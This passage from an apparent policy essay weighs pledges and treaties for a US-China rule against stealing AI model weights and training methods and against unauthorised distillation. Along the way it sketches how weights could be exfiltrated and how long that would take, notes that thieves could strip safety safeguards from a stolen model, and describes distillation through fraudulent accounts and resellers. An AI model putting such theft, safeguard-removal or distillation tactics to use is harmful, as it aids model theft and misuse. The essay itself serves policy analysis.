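But a treaty would have shared most of the pledge's problems. The accuser would still have had to prove who ordered a theft and for what purpose. The law firm Akin Gump's *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain* noted that the United States might not want to document its proof, because doing so could reveal how American intelligence had obtained it. By July 2018 the United States had not publicly used any of the pledge's procedures to signal a violation, so it probably would not have used a treaty's stronger procedures either.

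If negotiators had tried to define commercial advantage in a treaty, they would have had to decide whether stealing the design of a navigation system counts, and each side's answer would have revealed what its agencies wanted to keep stealing. The talks could easily have outlasted Obama's term, which had sixteen months left. The two governments agreed on the pledge within a few weeks of the first reports of sanctions, while Xi still wanted to protect his upcoming summit with Obama.

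There were good reasons to leave the understanding unspoken. The decline in theft began before the pledge, and Beijing had already learned a good deal about what Washington would tolerate from American reactions to the theft of personnel records. Without a public pledge, there would also have been no argument over whether China had broken one. The Diplomat warned in 2018 that repeated denunciations could backfire if China believed it had kept its word, because a state that expects to be accused whatever it does has less reason to hold back.

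A tacit understanding works best when each side can tell from the other's conduct whether it is following the rule. The 2015 pledge rules out cyber theft for commercial advantage, so a violation depends on why the thief wants a file, which the intrusion itself may not reveal. Such a rule would have been very hard to establish without stating it, and other governments could not have copied an unstated one. Before 2015, no Chinese leader had publicly accepted the distinction between commercial theft and other espionage.

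A political commitment was therefore probably the best form available, and the pledge's main faults were omissions. Without needing a treaty, the two governments could have attached a list of examples, such as drug formulas or commercial pricing data, that both would treat as commercial whatever the thief's motive. They could also have agreed on what evidence from one side would oblige the other to investigate.

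## What a rule against stealing AI models would have to cover

Obama and Xi never listed the secrets that their 2015 pledge protected, and an AI model would be among the hardest to classify. "Stealing an AI model" can also mean several things. A spy or an insider can copy the weights. Someone can take a developer's training methods by breaking into its network or through an employee. A company can distil a rival's model in violation of the rival's terms. An intelligence service can watch another country's AI projects to judge how advanced they are and what its government intends.

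| Act | Who is likely to do it | What the taker gains | Can the owner undo it? | Commercial or security? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying weights | A state service or an insider | The finished model | No, but the copy becomes outdated | Both |
| Taking training methods | A state service, a rival company or an employee | Knowledge of how to build models | No | Both, usually commercial first |
| Distillation against the terms | A company | Training data for its own model | No, but it can cut off further access | Mainly commercial |
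| Watching a rival's projects | A state service | A better estimate of abilities and intentions | No, but it keeps sole use of its model | Security |

### Copying the weights

To steal a model itself, a thief needs the file that contains its weights. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, estimated that this file takes up several terabytes for today's leading models, so removing it is difficult but possible. Toner heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023. At a steady 100 megabits per second, a speed many home connections reach, copying four terabytes would take a little under four days. At a tenth of that speed, which a thief might use to avoid notice, it would take about five weeks.

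Someone who steals a model's weights gets its abilities without the research team, the months of work or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it. Banerjee's informal post *Why Steal Model Weights?* argues that selling public access to a stolen model would probably be unprofitable, because a state such as Russia lacks the chips and the scale to undercut OpenAI. The weights also reveal little about how the developer trained the model. But a thief could remove the safeguards that stop the model from helping with weapons or mass surveillance. Banerjee also sees decent value in stealing an unreleased model that its developer uses internally, if that model speeds up AI research.

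A state that stole an AI model would have good reason to keep quiet about it. Banerjee points out that a developer can train its model to respond in a particular way to a secret passphrase, then try the passphrase on any model it suspects is a copy. This works only if the developer can query the copy, which it could not do if an intelligence agency kept the model to itself.

The developer cannot recall a stolen copy. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio similarly warned that companies cannot reverse a decision to publish a model's weights, and that the safeguards on published models are easier to remove. But the harm from a secret copy shrinks as better models appear. If freely available models are only a couple of months behind the best ones, as Banerjee supposes, a stolen model soon gives its holder little that others lack.

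Nobody appears to have publicly documented a case in which a state copied the weights of a leading American model. This is weak evidence that none has happened, since a thief would hide the theft and the victim might not notice it. The best-known leak of weights came in 2023, when someone posted Meta's LLaMA model online after the company had shared it with approved researchers, but that leak is not known to be the work of a foreign service. RAND, an American research institute, warned in 2024 that protecting weights might soon require far more investment. Toner says RAND's analysis found many areas where AI companies could improve their security immediately.

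### Taking the training methods

The thefts Toner describes involved other parts of AI development. In 2023 an intruder entered OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a US court convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who had taken large volumes of confidential files from Google, many of them about its AI chips. His was the first conviction on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act. In April hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to American AI companies. Toner does not attribute the OpenAI or Mercor thefts to a state.

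A training method can be much easier to take than weights, and its owner cannot make anyone who learns it forget it. Toner notes that an important insight may fit into one sentence, and that researchers often carry such insights from one employer to the next, sometimes across borders. Governments could agree not to bribe an engineer for documents, but they could hardly forbid a company to hire the engineer.

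An accused laboratory can also say it found the method itself. Toner calls Chinese AI scientists innovative and warns against basing policy on the assumption that China's progress comes only from theft. A matching method is therefore weak evidence of theft unless investigators can also show how the laboratory got it. The theft of chip designs is less of a danger, because a thief has limited use for them without access to advanced factories, the great majority of which the Taiwanese company TSMC operates.

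The main 2015 promise covered only theft over computer networks, while a weaker clause covered theft by insiders. A rule for AI would need to treat insiders and hackers alike, since either can steal the same document.

### Distillation against the provider's terms

Distillation usually starts with an ordinary customer account, through which a company collects a more advanced model's answers in bulk. Developers legitimately distil their own models, as Google does to make its smaller Gemini Flash models from larger ones. Academic researchers also distil commercial models, and providers largely accept this if the result will not compete with their product. The dispute is about companies that use the answers, often collected through false accounts, to build a competitor after agreeing to terms that forbid it.

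In February 2026 the American developer Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Defense One, 2026). That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily match. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that finding unauthorised distillation among legitimate requests would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack" (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*).

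Distillation gives a company less than the weights would. Toner says it can shorten or replace some stages of training but cannot be used to steal a whole model. A White House memo from April 2026 also acknowledged that models built this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", according to Asia Times. But ASIS, an association of security professionals, quoted the same memo as saying that these models can come close to the original's performance on selected tests at a fraction of the cost, and that developers can leave out its security protections.

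People who want sanctions often describe distillation as theft. Dmitri Alperovitch, the CrowdStrike co-founder who in 2015 accused China of continued hacking, attributed part of China's rapid progress to "theft via distillation", according to Just Security, a law and policy website. The legal position is less clear. Toner describes distillation as a breach of contract and says that recreating a competitor's training data could count as improper acquisition of trade secrets.

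A provider can close the accounts used for distillation, but it cannot take back what a rival's model has already learned. It can still make later campaigns less useful, and a rival needs another campaign for each new model it wants to imitate. Without an agreement, the victim can therefore limit distillation more easily than weight theft.

### Accusations and replies in 2026

American accusations became more specific during the year. In the White House memo of 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of distilling American models on an industrial scale, but he named no company. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the memo committed the administration to sharing information with AI companies, helping them develop defences and exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

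A day earlier the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a bill that would require the government to identify the companies responsible within 180 days and allow it to impose sanctions. The State Department reportedly told its diplomats on 24 April to warn other governments, and sent a formal message to Beijing. China's Foreign Ministry called the claims groundless and urged the United States to "respect facts".

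On 22 July, Kratsios made the first direct accusation against one company's new model, writing on X that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 with knowledge drawn from Anthropic's Fable 5. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned of possible sanctions, while the Commerce Department was investigating whether companies such as Moonshot had illegally obtained access to American chips. The White House adviser David Sacks had said in 2025 that there was "substantial evidence" of distillation by DeepSeek, but he now wrote that the "Kimi Panic needs to stop".

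The evidence for this accusation is disputed. In the opinion article *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances*, Khalid (2026) notes that Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 on 1 July and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. He quotes Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute, who thought this left no time to collect the data, train so large a model and release it. Moonshot credited its own architecture, and by mid-September the US government had published no proof. The timing is a strong argument against the idea that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable 5, but a weaker one against the claim that it used some of Fable 5's answers late in training. The word "restored" also implies that some customers had access before July.

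On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, set out their case in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and listed American models that each had used. It described resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where requests come from, and premium subscriptions that teams of developers shared. It also recommended that American companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the collected data less valuable.

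Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. It says that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 that September, while DeepSeek had first released R1 in January 2025. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published under a permissive licence. These may be careless dates and an over-inclusive list, and they do not refute the general charge, which matches what several American companies reported from their own systems. But they suggest that the lists need checking before anyone treats them as evidence of a breach.

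The agencies also claimed more than the public evidence supports. They called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". Toner had told the Senate in April that distillation was unlikely to be the sole or even the primary reason Chinese developers keep up. *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours sanctions, acknowledges that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any one laboratory. The agencies may have classified evidence, but outsiders cannot assess it.

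China answered the next day. Its Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless, said distillation was a "common practice" among AI developers worldwide, and suggested that American companies might be distilling Chinese models, according to The Business Times' *China ‘willing’ to hold AI talks with US despite row over models* (2026). It said China would take countermeasures if the United States acted against its AI companies on these grounds, but was willing to hold talks based on "equality and mutual benefit". Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) adds that the ministry accused Washington of pursuing a monopoly of the AI industry. A Fudan University research centre in Shanghai had similarly described the April memo as part of a new round of technology controls.

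Beijing's reply leaves more room for a rule against copying weights than for one against distillation. The ministry defended distillation as normal, and Chinese companies say everyone does it, so China would have to accept the American view of the practice to agree to a ban. A promise not to copy weights would only require China to renounce something it already denies doing, as the 2015 pledge did.

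The two rules would also require different things of governments. A government can order its own services not to steal weights, but to stop distillation it has to police private companies. The advisory says that the Chinese companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", but the 2015 pledge forbade governments to "conduct or knowingly support" theft, and a government can know what a company is doing without supporting it. To cover distillation, negotiators would have to add a duty to stop it.

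### Both a product and a security asset

The 2015 pledge's test of purpose is already difficult to apply to navigation software. It is harder to apply to a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence, because the same file can be used to answer a bank's customers and to analyse intercepted messages.

American policy treats frontier models as both commercial products and national security tools. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, orders agencies to make "the most advanced frontier models broadly available to national security professionals without delay". Khalid cites a press report that the NSA was preparing Mythos, an Anthropic model, for offensive cyber operations. If China copied such a model, it could reasonably claim that what it took was part of an American weapons programme, even if a Chinese company later sold a product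 based on it.

American officials make the same connection in the other direction. The Tribune's *US NSA and other agencies warn China AI firms copying capabilities* reports on an advisory in which the agencies warn that better Chinese models could strengthen military and cyberattack capabilities used against the United States. Supporters of sanctions fear that abilities extracted by private laboratories will reach the Chinese armed forces. In their view, even distillation, the most commercial of the four acts, has security consequences.

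A rule about model weights should forbid copying them for any purpose. An accuser would then not have to prove a commercial motive, which is the hardest part of showing a breach of the 2015 pledge. States would be conceding more than they did in that pledge, because their intelligence services would have to give up something they might want for national security. But the rule would cover much less than a ban on every intrusion into private companies, because it applies to only one kind of file.

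### Watching a rival's projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued that great powers can deter each other from using AI to seek dominance. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state came close to building AI that would give it lasting superiority, its rivals would see a threat to their survival and disable the project. A government that expects this has less reason to attempt it. The rivals might first spy on the project, then secretly sabotage its training, and in the extreme case attack its data centres.

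The threat of sabotage works only if rivals can see what the others are building. Suppose a government would lose 100 if its rival achieved dominance and 20 from the conflict that sabotage would cause, and that sabotage always succeeds. Attacking is the better choice if it thinks the rival's chance of dominance is above 20 percent. If it knows little about the rival's project and guesses 30 percent, it attacks. If its spies' reports lower that estimate to 10 percent, it holds back, and both sides avoid an unnecessary conflict.

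On this view a rule should forbid copying a rival's AI model but tolerate spying to learn what the model can do. Learning how capable it is lets an intelligence service judge whether there is anything to fear. Copying it also gives the service those capabilities, and each additional copy is one that terrorists or other states might obtain, a danger that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want governments to guard against. A copy could restore the balance and calm a state that had fallen behind, but the leading state would probably respond by hiding its projects more thoroughly, which would leave its rivals guessing again.

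Both governments have reason to keep watching each other. NSPM-11 directs the intelligence agencies to prioritise collecting and analysing foreign AI technologies, and to help American companies defend against "malicious distillation attacks". President Trump has also ruled out sharing the American lead. "When you're leading, you don't open it up," he said after the September summit, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Without inspections or openness, spying is likely to remain an important source of information about companies' unannounced projects.

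The memorandum does not draw the line suggested here, however. It defines the technologies to collect on so broadly that they include AI models, and gives "strategic competitiveness" as one reason for concern, alongside national and economic security. A Chinese official could read it as permission to copy Chinese models for the benefit of American industry.

Critics doubt that monitoring would reassure anyone. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued that governments can count chips and data centres but may miss an advance in algorithms, and may not notice rapid progress in time. More aggressive spying could also provoke the crisis it is meant to prevent. Other critics object to the nuclear comparison because nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM depends on a readiness to strike first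 on uncertain evidence. In the illustration, the spies could just as easily raise the estimate from 10 to 30 percent and cause an attack that would not have happened without their report.

These objections weaken the theory of deterrence more than the case for tolerating observation. If governments already find it hard to judge each other's progress, a rule that stopped them from looking would make their estimates worse. Arnold's point about provocation is harder to answer, because the same access can serve several purposes. The satellite clauses of 1972 protected cameras that could photograph a missile but not steal it. An agent inside a laboratory's network, however, can read its test results, copy its model or damage its next training run, and a victim who finds the agent may not know which was planned.

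File size helps distinguish spying on a model from stealing it. A report on a model's test results might take up four megabytes, while the weights might take up four terabytes, a million times more. An intruder who removed only documents was probably not taking the model, and a company that limits and records large transfers out of its network has some chance of catching one who was. Governments could agree that moving or keeping another country's weights is a breach, even if an intelligence service says it only wanted to test them. Running a copy is probably the best way to learn what a model can do, but the service could then use that copy for other purposes.

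Training methods cannot be divided so clearly. A service that reads research notes to find out how advanced a laboratory is also learns how it got there, and the same page may contain both. A realistic rule would let the service read the notes but forbid it to pass them to companies, which again raises the problem of proving what happened to the information.

A foreign government can learn a good deal about models already on sale by using them as a customer. It most needs spies to assess the models that developers keep for internal use, which by Banerjee's reasoning are also the ones most worth stealing. Developers will therefore guard those models closely against every intruder, including spies who want to assess a model without stealing it.

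## Tacit, informal or treaty: the forms compared for AI models

A government that wants other states not to steal its companies' model weights, but accepts that they will watch its AI projects, can seek that rule in several forms. It can signal the rule through its own conduct and its reactions to thefts. Its leaders or intelligence services can agree on the rule privately with their counterparts. Two governments can publish matching pledges, as Obama and Xi did in 2015, or sign a treaty with some means of checking compliance. These forms do not suit weight theft and distillation equally well, because a thief needs to copy a model's weights only once, while a company distilling a rival's model has to query it repeatedly.

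### The four forms side by side

| | Tacit rule | Private understanding | Matching public pledges | Treaty with verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deniability | A state can deny the theft and the rule | Both, unless its partner talks | Only the theft | Only the theft, and less easily if checks work |
| Speed | No talks, but a long period of watching | Days or weeks | Weeks or months | Usually years |
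| Precision | Poor | As good as the parties wish, but few people know the terms | Fair, though each side may publish its own wording | Best |
| Strength of commitment | Fear of retaliation | Adds the leaders' credit with each other | Adds a public reputational stake | Adds a larger stake and a legal claim |
| Control over companies | None | Little | Some, through existing regulators | Most, because states can promise to pass laws |

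A tacit rule is more workable for model weights than it was for company secrets, because a rule that forbids copying for any purpose lets each side know exactly what to avoid. Neither side can see whether the other is complying, however.

A private understanding between states would be harder to enforce because companies would not know about it, and the evidence of a theft is usually on their networks. A developer that has never heard of the rule has no reason to preserve the records that would prove a state broke it.

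The effect of a rule against distillation depends on a government's power over the companies that do it. Beijing already has some of that power. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that China's interim rules on generative AI let regulators inspect the training data and algorithms behind services that companies offer to the public in mainland China. Inspectors could therefore look for answers copied from American models without a new law. But a company that only publishes a model's weights for download may not count as offering a service, and so may fall outside the rules. Beijing has not used this power against distillation, mainly because it does not regard the practice as wrong.

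### Weight theft and the value of a promise

Under the earlier inequality, a promise holds if g ≤ q(V + R). With the same invented values, the value of cooperation, V, is 12, and the reputational stake, R, is 4 for an informal promise and 10 for a treaty. A cheat can therefore lose at most 16 under an informal promise and 22 under a treaty.

Model weights make this condition unusually hard to meet because the thief gets the whole model at once. A company that finds hackers reading its commercial files can end the thief's benefit by shutting them out, but a copied model keeps working after the theft is discovered. Suppose a copy is worth 7.5 to the thief in the first three months and half as much in each following quarter, as newer models overtake it, for a total of 15. If the victim needs six months to trace the theft, the thief has already gained 11.25, or three quarters of the total, which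 retaliation cannot take back.

The table applies the condition to weights and to distillation. All the gains and probabilities are invented.

| Case | Expected gain (g) | Chance of exposure (q) | Expected loss, informal | Expected loss, treaty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, theft sure to succeed and hard to trace | 15 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 4.4 | Neither holds |
| Weights, theft sure to succeed but usually traced | 15 | 0.7 | 11.2 | 15.4 | Only the treaty holds |
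| Weights, one attempt in ten succeeds | 1.5 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 4.4 | Both hold |
| Distillation, ban on "knowing support" | 2 | 0.06 | 1.0 | 1.3 | Neither holds |
| Distillation, duty to act on complaints | 2 | 0.6 | 9.6 | 13.2 | Both hold |

Legal form changes the result only in the second row, where a treaty prevents a theft that a pledge would not, provided the chance of exposure is between about 68 and 94 percent. Treaty inspections seem unlikely to raise the chance that far, because a stolen model of several terabytes fits on one large hard drive, and inspectors would have to find it inside an intelligence service. Counting a country's AI chips would not help much either, since a service that runs a copy for its own analysts needs far fewer chips than a company that trains a model or serves millions of customers.

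The evidence would have to come from the developer's own records of large transfers out of its network, which it can keep whether or not its government has signed a treaty. A treaty adds something if those records are good enough to bring exposure to 70 percent, but negotiating one is wasted effort if they are poor.

Better security has a larger effect than legal form. In the third row, the developer's security lets only one theft attempt in ten succeed. This cuts the expected gain from 15 to 1.5, so a modest informal promise is enough. The calculation assumes that a failed attempt can also be exposed and counts as a breach. A rule on model weights should therefore cover attempts, which the 2015 pledge did not mention.

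The third row also depends on the two governments having valuable cooperation to lose. In late 2026 that cooperation rested partly on a trade truce that they had extended for only two months, until 10 January 2027. If continued cooperation were worth 3 instead of 12, the expected loss from breaking an informal promise would be 0.2 × 7 = 1.4, slightly less than the gain. By this calculation a treaty would still hold, with an expected loss of 0.2 × 13 = 2.6, but governments on such poor terms would have trouble concluding one.

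No agreement, whether tacit, informal or a treaty, protects a model that a rival believes will decide the balance of power. If a copy is worth 100 to the rival, stealing it gains more than the 22 the rival can lose by breaking a treaty, even if it is certain to be caught. The developer then has to rely on its own security.

### Distillation, campaign by campaign

Each campaign to distil a rival's model leaves traces at the provider and gains the company only a little. The last two rows of the table therefore assume that a campaign is worth 2 and that the provider detects 60 percent of campaigns. If evidence that officials knew about the campaign turns up in one in ten detected cases, the chance of proving a breach of a promise like that of 2015, not to "knowingly support" the practice, is 6 percent. At that level, neither a pledge nor a treaty restrains anyone.

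If governments promised instead to investigate every documented complaint and report what they had done, the accuser would not need to prove what officials knew. If a government ignored a complaint, the government that sent it would know the promise had been broken. The chance of exposure would then be close to the chance that the provider notices the campaign, so an informal promise would be enough. A press statement with this wording might therefore succeed where a treaty with the old wording would fail.

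China's Commerce Ministry calls distillation common practice, and neither a tacit understanding, an informal one nor a treaty can establish a rule that one side rejects. The dispute may become less important. Khalid cites Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute, who argues that distillation matters less each year, because every laboratory would already be at the frontier if copying outputs were enough. This shows that distillation is not enough by itself, but it could still save a company months of work. If Lambert is right about the trend, Beijing will give up less by conceding the point in a few years than it would now, and Washington has less reason to hold up a rule on weights over distillation.

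### How long the models wait

The superpowers' arms treaties took two to eight years to negotiate, whereas the leading AI models in 2026 changed within months. Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May and established it in September, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. In the four months it took to agree to these talks, Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 and Moonshot released Kimi K3. The same newspaper describes China as only slightly behind the United States in AI.

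If a new model takes the lead every three months, a treaty that takes two years to conclude leaves eight leading models unprotected in the meantime, compared with one or two for a pledge that takes four months. A government that expects a ban also has a reason to steal what it can before the ban takes effect, and longer talks give it more time.

Fast progress would not make a ban on copying weights obsolete, however, because the ban would also cover new models. Definitions based on technical thresholds, such as the computing power used in training, would become outdated, as would lists of named models. Negotiators could avoid both by covering any weights that the developer has not published. The main drawback of a slow treaty would then be that models were unprotected until it took effect. The two governments could cover that period with a pledge, then turn the pledge into a treaty later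 if they still wanted one.

### What Washington and Beijing chose in 2026

Everything the two presidents agreed about AI in 2026 was informal. On 20 September, after meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the dialogue and said Washington had proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that could threaten national security. Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own account of the results.

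The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a channel for "SI incidents". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency, announced a dialogue on artificial intelligence and a channel for AI-related incidents. Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the new term. China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this, and replied that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

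Separate texts let each government keep its own vocabulary, as the separate lists of 2015 and the Shanghai Communiqué did. Differences in wording are harmless in an agreement to hold talks but would matter in a rule on theft. Trump's officials use "super intelligence" for AI in general, whereas many researchers reserve the word for systems far more capable than people. A state accused of copying an ordinary commercial model could argue that the rule covered only super intelligence in the researchers' sense.

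Less is publicly known about the incident channel than about the 2015 complaints procedure. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported the day before the Shenzhen summit opened that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026), Bessent had said in a speech on 10 November that he wanted the channel to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems" and expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release.

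Trump and Xi met again for an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human control of military AI, but his wording left the rule unclear. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. Only the first version would clearly cover a drone choosing a target.

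VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks, so no text can settle exactly what was agreed. In the Chinese account, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes from Xinhua, Xi says that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", without mentioning the armed forces. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the arrangement will work. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless someone defines which decisions humans must make.

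The Shenzhen understanding resembles Robert Kennedy's oral promise about the missiles in Turkey, except that one side announced the understanding within a day. The announcement raised expectations of China but gave no one a way to tell whether China was meeting them.

On the same Friday, Trump said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China, and reports that nobody had explained what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. Trump still opposes global rules, and VOA quotes him as rejecting "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. A Chinese spokesman, asked on 28 September whether the bilateral dialogue was enough to govern AI globally, said China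 wanted the United Nations to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

None of these public agreements mentions the theft of models. Khalid writes that distillation was on the reported American agenda for the September talks, but it appears in neither government's published results. George Chen of the Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told The Straits Times that sensitive issues such as distillation could come up in later meetings, once the two sides trusted each other more. The closest Chinese phrase is in Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), where Foreign Minister Wang Yi says the presidents agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". That phrase more naturally describes how people use a model than how they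 obtained it.

The presidents also seem to have kept an espionage dispute out of the Shenzhen meeting. Allegations of Chinese spying around Nvidia's former chief executive had filled the news for days, and China had called them a smear, but Bessent said the matter did not come up.

The agreement that comes closest to addressing model theft does not include China. In mid-November the *Financial Times* reported that the United States and eight partners would work together to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). This cooperation could make theft harder, which by the earlier calculation is worth more than a change of legal form, but it does not commit the suspected thief to any restraint.

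At the end of November, Trump and Xi had one more meeting planned for the year, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Reuters expected them to discuss tariff cuts and the trade truce. No report published by the end of November listed model theft on the agenda.

### The case for saying nothing

Scholars have written little in favour of a purely tacit rule on AI models, but the argument for one can be drawn from work on older rivalries. States can teach each other limits by reacting differently to different acts. Washington responded mildly to the theft of its personnel records but brought indictments over the theft of company secrets, and Beijing could learn from the difference. The United States could respond quietly when it finds a spy reading a laboratory's test results, and impose severe sanctions if it finds one copying weights. This would need no written agreement or Senate vote,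 and Trump could do it while rejecting every form of regulation.

The weakness of tacit understandings is that states learn the limits by crossing them. With most spying this is tolerable, because a state can bear the loss of one set of files and the next thief is more cautious. With model weights, the first violation might be the theft of the country's best model. Since nobody has publicly documented such a theft by a state, Beijing has never seen how Washington would react to one.

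American officials also sent a confusing signal in 2026 by condemning distillation in much the same language they would use for stealing weights. A Chinese official could conclude that Washington would be equally angry about either. A tacit rule would require the United States to complain less about distillation, the lesser act, and the affected companies would resent that.

A private understanding avoids part of the problem, because the parties can say where the line is. The CIA and the KGB had a channel for such talks, and Trump and Xi have the personal relationship for them. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump told Xi the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge." That condition is also the best reason not to rely on such a promise. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and Xi may have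 regarded the 2015 pledge as a personal commitment to Obama. Without a written text, Trump's successor could not hold Beijing to the understanding, and might not know that American agencies had made promises too.

### The case for a public pledge

Khalid argues that the two governments have never tried the easier option of "agreeing on conduct". He suggests, for example, agreeing on kinds of civilian infrastructure that both would leave alone, and on what each should do when an autonomous system does something neither government ordered. He doesn't propose a rule on model weights, and he warns that American grievances over distillation could ruin the talks. His reasoning still supports a pledge on weights, as long as it leaves out distillation. Because China already denies copying models, both sides can describe the conduct such a pledge would cover without accusing each other.

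An opinion article in The Indian Express, *US and China are unlikely to limit the development*, starts from a more pessimistic premise but reaches a compatible view. It argues that neither country will slow its AI development while the other races ahead, but that both would lose if dangerous capabilities spread to malicious actors. Model theft can spread those capabilities. Criminals who copied an American model could use it against Chinese banks, so Beijing has some interest in American weights staying secure, even if it would like a copy of its own.

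A new pledge would start with less credibility than the one made in 2015, because American officials have concluded that China later resumed commercial theft. This matters less if developers guard their weights well. In the third row of the table, an informal promise would hold even with no reputational stake, since 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 still exceeds the expected gain of 1.5. If theft is easy, even a state with a spotless reputation would be tempted to break its promise.

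A second objection is that the bargain would require Beijing to give up more than Washington, so Beijing would probably ask for something in return. The most valuable unpublished models are mostly American, while DeepSeek and some other Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so American agencies have no need to steal them. Advanced chips look like a poor offer. Khalid points out that when Washington cleared exports of Nvidia's H200 chip in December 2025, Beijing told customs officers not to admit it. American officials were tightening chip controls again in the week of the Shenzhen summit.

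Washington might offer reciprocal restraint that is worth more to China. It could promise not to copy Chinese companies' unreleased models, or limit how it punishes distillation. Limiting punishment would be unpopular with American developers, who regard their complaint about distillation as justified, but the United States would be giving up a threat it has found hard to carry out against companies with little business in America.

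### The case for a treaty

States generally comply better with binding agreements than with informal ones, as Verdier reports from earlier research, though treaties often require less of them. The strongest argument for a binding agreement on model weights is that a ban on stealing them makes most sense as part of a larger agreement that limits how fast either country develops AI.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies and governments to pace the development of the most capable models. Zhao observes that Amodei's essay combines this call with measures to preserve the American lead, including a block on chip sales to China and steps to prevent the theft of weights. If two governments did agree to slow down, stealing would become the easiest way round the limit, because a country that had trained nothing new could still acquire the other's latest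 model. A treaty on pace would therefore need a clause on weights. The treaty would also raise V by giving both governments more cooperation to lose, and its inspectors would already be checking laboratories for another purpose. States likewise agreed to protect embassy archives as part of a larger bargain.

Amodei presents the measures against theft as protections for the leading side, not as something to negotiate with Beijing. Zhao expects China to judge the proposal by its effect on competition as well as safety. When reporters asked about the essay, a Chinese spokesman criticised talk of threats and took no position on pacing.

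In October China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, called for discussion of "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). His reported remarks concerned risk and shared prosperity, not theft. Trump's objection to "globalist regulation" would probably block a worldwide treaty during his term. It applies less clearly to a bilateral ban on stealing weights, which would protect American companies instead of stifling them.

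A treaty would also have to settle who decides whether a theft took place. Negotiators could appoint a panel of experts from third countries to examine the victim's network records. This would be more likely to expose a theft convincingly than inspecting the accused would. But the developer would have to let foreigners study the defences around its most valuable files, and the United States has been reluctant to let international bodies judge matters that affect its security. A panel that could see only what the victim chose to show would convince fewer people.

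### A public pledge with private procedures

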